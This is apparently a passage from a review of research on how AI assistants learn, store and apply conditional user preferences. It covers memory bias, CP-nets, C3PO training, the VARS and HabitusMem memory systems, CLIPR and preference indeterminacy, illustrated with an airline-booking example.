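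The 105 scenarios pair professional tasks with memories about unrelated parts of the user's life, such as impatience or thrift. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these memories worsened 38% to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

These figures show how severe the effect can be rather than how common it is, because the researchers had an AI system revise each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. When they replaced the memories with ones written for other scenarios, the effect shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

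An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories helped less here than it had with Gemini's letters. It reduced the share of settings that GPT-5.4 got wrong from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% when the memories were neutral. In Llama 3.3 70B, the irrelevant memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit order, such as one to save money. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. This again points to a bias in how the model acts.

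Filtering the notes before the model sees them can also fail. A filter based on a small language model removed every irrelevant memory from these scenarios, where the personal and professional topics were far apart. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. In one of these cases, the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which is relevant to meal planning because it suggests that the user is vegetarian.

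The effect also persisted with three widely used memory programs, which automatically select what to save from a conversation. Dabas and colleagues found that these programs often dropped the personal setting and stored the preference as a general instruction. If a traveller mentions always buying the cheapest lunch, the program might save the note "always choose the cheapest option", and an assistant reading it before booking a flight could not tell that it was about lunch.

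## Methods for learning and storing the condition

If the memory program had saved "when buying lunch, choose the cheapest option", the assistant could at least have worked out that the note wasn't about flights. Developers can write such conditions into a formal structure, train a model to respect them, save them as text, or have the assistant ask about them.

### Conditional preference networks

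A conditional preference network, or CP-net, maps which preferences depend on which features. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) ask the user to name each feature's parents, which are the other features that affect the user's preference among its values. A table then ranks the feature's values, all else being equal, for every combination of its parents' values.

Suppose a traveller likes JetBlue's planes but prefers Delta when they have to change planes, because Delta has better airport lounges. Their CP-net has three features:

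| Feature | Parent | Preference, all else equal |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | None | $200 over $300 |
| Stops | None | Nonstop over one stop |
| Airline | Stops | JetBlue over Delta if nonstop, Delta over JetBlue if one stop |

At any one fare, these rules rank all four kinds of flight: nonstop JetBlue, nonstop Delta, one-stop Delta, one-stop JetBlue. The airline rule orders the first two and the last two, and the rule about stops orders the middle two.

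With two fares, there are eight tickets and 28 pairs. The network ranks all 12 pairs in which the fares are equal. In the other 16 pairs, one ticket costs $200 and the other $300. The network ranks ten of these, because the cheaper ticket is for the same flight or a better one. It does not rank the remaining six, because the cheaper ticket is for a worse flight. One of the six is nonstop JetBlue at $300 against nonstop Delta at $200, the choice the booking assistant got wrong.

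The network doesn't determine that choice because it contains no trade-off rate. Boutilier and colleagues point out that all-else-equal rules don't specify trade-offs, which require weights and stronger assumptions. A developer could add a feature for whether the posted fares are close and make it a parent of the airline feature, but someone would then have to decide what counts as close.

Recording a tie can also make the preferences contradictory. Suppose the traveller prefers JetBlue on private trips and Delta on business trips, and the developer records that they are indifferent between the two kinds of trip. Then private JetBlue beats private Delta, private Delta ties with business Delta, business Delta beats business JetBlue, and business JetBlue ties with private JetBlue. Boutilier and colleagues show that no ranking can satisfy such a network. Leaving the entry for the trip's purpose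 blank avoids the contradiction.

Finding the best ticket is easy if every combination is for sale. The assistant starts with the features that have no parents, picks the preferred value of each, and works down. If only one-stop flights are left, this gives Delta at $200. If that ticket has sold out, the assistant has to compare the ones that remain, which can be much harder. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), this comparison is NP-hard even when no preferences depend on each other in a circle, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large network, though a network with three features is small enough to avoid the problem.

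### Learning a network from questions

An assistant can test whether the airline preference depends on stops by asking the traveller to choose between JetBlue and Delta for a nonstop flight, then for a one-stop flight at the same fare. If the answer reverses, stops must be a parent of airline. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) calls two comparisons like this, which differ only in the suspected condition, a conflict pair.

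One conflict pair is enough to reveal a condition, but ruling out conditions can take far more questions. Alanazi and colleagues calculate that, with 20 yes-or-no features, a learner needs at least 40 comparisons in the worst case if each preference can depend on at most one other feature, and at least 10,485,760 if each can depend on all the others. Networks with no conditions are among the hardest to confirm, because the learner has to check that each preference holds for every combination of features it might depend on. This is a numerical version of Sen's argument that nobody can demonstrate that a judgement is basic.

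An earlier algorithm by Koriche and Zanuttini also lets the learner present a complete network and ask whether it is right. If ten of the 20 features each depend on one other feature, their formula gives a maximum of 84 questions. However, few travellers could point out an error in a complete network.

Learning from whatever comparisons are available is harder. Alanazi and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn these networks from arbitrary comparisons once a preference can depend on two or more features. Efficient learning is possible when the two options in each comparison differ in only one feature. Tickets on a booking page usually differ in several, so a purchase history is a poor substitute for well-chosen questions. Most of these results assume that the user never makes a mistake, although Alanazi and colleagues adapt their method for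 the simplest networks to tolerate some wrong or missing answers.

### Training a model on where feedback applies

Users usually give feedback in sentences, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) introduces C3PO, a method that turns one such sentence into training data about the situations in which it applies.

GPT-4 first lists categories of request that the feedback might affect, then writes two kinds of prompt for each category. The feedback applies to in-scope prompts. Near-scope prompts look related, but the model should answer them as before. Out-of-scope prompts, which have nothing to do with the feedback, come from an existing dataset. In one example, the feedback was to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanations. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" was in scope, "Is Python or Julia more popular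 for NLP?" was near scope, and "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" was out of scope.

The model being trained answers all the prompts, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimizes

loss = DPO loss on in-scope prompts + λ₁ × imitation loss on out-of-scope prompts + λ₂ × imitation loss on near-scope prompts

The first term trains the model to prefer the revised answers to the originals. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, penalize it for making its original answers less likely.

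Stephan and colleagues tested the method on the small model Mistral 7B with 100 pieces of feedback, half of them written by GPT-4. The first score in the table measures how much better the answers followed the feedback where it applied, and its maximum is 1. The second score measures how much the answers changed in the same respect on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and its ideal value is zero.

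| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating the revised answers, plus the original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

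C3PO produced somewhat lower adherence than putting the feedback in the prompt, but it caused less than a third as much unwanted change. The other ways of reducing unwanted change reduced adherence more. The prompting results may be a poor guide to current models, since a short instruction worked well for Gemini 3 Pro's formal letters. GPT-4 also wrote many of the test prompts and judged most of the answers, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4's interpretation of when each sentence of feedback applies.

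The method teaches that same idea. Given "I like JetBlue", GPT-4 might well write a near-scope prompt in which JetBlue costs $900, because most people mind paying that much. Nothing in that input indicates that this traveller avoids JetBlue on work trips.

Each piece of feedback needs its own round of training. Stephan and colleagues trained on two pieces separately and added both sets of changes to the model's weights, with almost no loss in performance on either, but they tested only ten pairs. The context-aware reward model avoids this extra training because it takes the condition as an input.

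### Memories that store condition–action rules

Preferences stored as text are easier to inspect and correct than preferences stored as changes to a model's weights. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system called VARS that saves each preference as a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". A small language model extracts these pairs from conversations.

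VARS labels each rule as global or conditional. Global rules go into every prompt, up to a limit of ten, while conditional rules are included only if they match the current request. A rule counts as global if its condition contains a word such as "always", or if the condition has fewer than three words and no specialist terms. This shortcut could apply some preferences too broadly. For example, "work trips" has two words, so unless it counts as a specialist term, a preference for Delta on work trips would go into every prompt.

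The system also learns which rules to retrieve for each user. It represents the user as a set of numbers that raise or lower each rule's chance of being retrieved. It adjusts these numbers based on the user's replies, treating a reply such as "thanks" as a good sign and "incorrect" as a bad one. Hao and colleagues tested the system with 60 simulated users, who had an average of 43 preferences each and worked through 60 sessions of mathematics and coding problems.

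| Memory | Problems solved | Sessions that ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% |
| Written summaries of past sessions | 54.4% | 28.8% |
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% |
| Same kind of rules, without learning about the user | 52.0% | 44.3% |
| All rules in every prompt | 50.9% | 33.4% |

VARS reduced timeouts and the amount users had to type, but its advantage over summaries in problems solved was not statistically significant. Both simpler ways of using the saved rules did worse than having no memory, so saving the rules with their conditions was not enough by itself. One reason is that the assistant, an 8-billion-parameter model, often treated the structured rules as background data and followed ordinary sentences more readily. Hao and colleagues also report that only 38% of the preferences their extractor produced on a test set were correct, although it found nearly all the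 real ones.

### Evidence, scope and status

A condition can itself be uncertain or out of date. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, store each belief about a user with three labels: the evidence for it, its scope, and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. A record for the traveller might read:

prefers JetBlue | evidence: paid $20 extra, refused $100 extra | scope: similar fares | status: active

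From this record, unlike the note "prefers JetBlue", an assistant could see that nobody has tested a $60 price difference. For each request, a 9-billion-parameter language model writes new records from the raw history, keeping only the relevant beliefs. A larger model then reads the records and acts.

Lu and colleagues tested two models as the assistant on two benchmarks. One has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about how to answer a user, and the other has 771 tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, which the assistant attempted four times each. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and the percentage of tasks it completed on all four attempts.

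| What the assistant reads | Qwen: questions | Qwen: tasks | DeepSeek: questions | DeepSeek: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 44.6% | 1.8% | 26.6% | 1.3% |
| Best of five other memory systems on each measure | 48.9% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 9.3% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 13.1% | 48.4% | 12.8% |
| HabitusMem without the three labels | 52.4% | 17.3% | 46.5% | 13.6% |
| The full history | 56.9% | 13.0% | 52.7% | 11.0% |

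HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems, but its labels account for little of the improvement. A version trained to write plain notes scored one or two points lower on the questions and completed more tasks on all four attempts. Selecting beliefs to fit the request mattered much more. When the researchers hid the request from the model writing the records, accuracy on the questions fell to 40% for Qwen and 34% for DeepSeek.

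These benchmarks may contain few conditional preferences. For each request in the main training set, the researchers added the relevant preference to the records with the scope "always".

A smaller test of scope used ten conversations in which a user had a preference that applied only with a partner, then asked about an occasion without the partner. HabitusMem recorded the condition correctly all ten times. With these records, Qwen answered correctly in all ten cases, compared with seven when it read plain notes. DeepSeek answered correctly in only two, although it had the same records. Both assistants also usually kept using preferences that the user had asked them to forget, even when the record marked them as withdrawn.

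Writing the records takes about 17 seconds on one graphics processor for each new request, but the assistant then reads about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of almost 32,000.

### Choosing a question that varies the condition

An assistant cannot store a condition that the user has never revealed. If the assistant suspects that such a condition exists, it can ask a question whose answer depends on that condition.

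Suppose an assistant is considering two hypotheses. On the first, JetBlue is worth $50 extra to the traveller on every trip. On the second, it is worth $50 on private trips but only $10 on business trips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with $20 of value counting as one point, the hypotheses give these chances of choosing JetBlue:

| Question | Worth $50 on every trip | Worth $50 on private trips, $10 on business trips |
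|---|---|---|
| Private trip, JetBlue costs $30 more | 73% | 73% |
| Business trip, equal fares | 92% | 62% |
| Business trip, JetBlue costs $30 more | 73% | 27% |
| Business trip, JetBlue costs $100 more | 8% | 1% |

Questions about private trips don't help distinguish the hypotheses, whatever the fares. For business trips, a $30 fare gap separates them best because it is halfway between $10 and $50. If the assistant starts out undecided and the traveller picks JetBlue at that gap, its confidence in the first hypothesis rises to 73%. The same choice at equal fares would raise it to only 60%, because most travellers would choose JetBlue under either hypothesis.

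One answer isn't conclusive, and a question like this tests only a condition the assistant already suspects. The assistant could instead ask an open question, such as "When would you not want JetBlue?" The user might then mention work trips without the assistant having to guess that they matter.

### Turning conversations into rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that uses a language model to find useful questions to ask the user. The model reads example tasks and notes how the possible actions differ. For example, if some drinks are hot and others cold, and the user hasn't said which they like, CLIPR asks. It then turns the answers into a short list of rules.

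CLIPR later compares its decisions with the user's feedback. If accuracy drops unusually far, it can ask another question and propose a change to the rules. It adopts the change only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions made since its last check.

On three sets of simulated household tasks, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 83%, 44% and 60% for the best alternative on each. It also made up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than a method that learns from every correction. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR's accuracy was 84% on familiar kinds of task, compared with 70% for a system that asked similar questions but kept the transcript instead of writing rules. On unfamiliar tasks, the two were almost equal, at 87% and 85%.

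Writing a preference as a rule can still drop its condition, as in a sample conversation from the paper. CLIPR asks whether the user likes a cold or a hot drink with a meal, and the user answers "Cold, always." The resulting rule is "Always serve drinks cold", with no mention of meals. The user may have meant all drinks, but the question covered only drinks with meals. The same user wants no caffeine after 2 pm, which CLIPR changes to no caffeine after lunch.

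Checking a new rule against past decisions wouldn't catch such a mistake if every past drink came with a meal. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are fairly stable and leave more complex conditional preferences to future work. Their results therefore show that asking helps, but not that it recovers complicated conditions.

### Noticing that the preferences leave a choice open

An assistant will ask only if it notices that it doesn't know enough to settle the choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models written preferences and questions about them, some of which could not be answered from those preferences. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B. They did much worse on the unanswerable questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings.

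Suppose a traveller ranks free changes above lounge access, and lounge access above an extra bag. One ticket includes only free changes, and another includes both lounge access and the bag. The ranking doesn't determine which package is better. In such comparisons, all four models almost always chose the option with the highest-ranked item, even when the other option had 20 items. Their responses rarely mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

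The models made different mistakes on another task, where they had to connect several stated comparisons. Claude and Gemini often gave an answer when none followed from the comparisons, or rejected the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop too early and answer that two items were not comparable when a chain of comparisons connected them.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped on some tasks. On the chained comparisons, the option made Gemini better at recognizing unanswerable questions, but Claude also chose it when the question had an answer. Letting the models write programs didn't help them compare packages, because they built the same assumption into the code.

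These were abstract problems with long ranked lists, so the accuracy figures may not apply to travel bookings. But the six open pairs in the three-feature CP-net are questions of this type. In a network that small, the developer could write a program that reliably finds those pairs and makes the assistant ask about them.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to bring people's comparisons closer to the formula that a learning system assumes, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants watched pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game and chose the path they preferred from each pair. Some systems assume that people add up the points the vehicle earns on each path, while others assume that people judge regret, which is how far the vehicle's decisions fall short of the best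 ones.

Showing participants the relevant number for each path, or training them to calculate it, moved their choices towards the intended formula. The effect of training carried over to a different game for adding up points but not for regret, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some formulas and settings but not others. Training people to add up points made their answers fit that formula better, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

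One objection to this training is that it fits people to the model, when the model should fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. They could be fairly confident of this because they had taught the participants how many points everything in the game was worth. A traveller's tastes have no known point values. If people construct some preferences when asked, as Slovic and Tversky argued, training them to answer differently might change the preferences too.

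Whether the objection applies to conditional preferences depends on the new question. "Which would you book for a work trip if JetBlue cost $30 more?" states a condition that the traveller would otherwise have to guess, and leaves them free to choose either airline. "Ignore the price and tell us which airline is better" would also produce more consistent answers, but a model that scores only airlines would fit those answers very well and then book JetBlue even if it cost $900.
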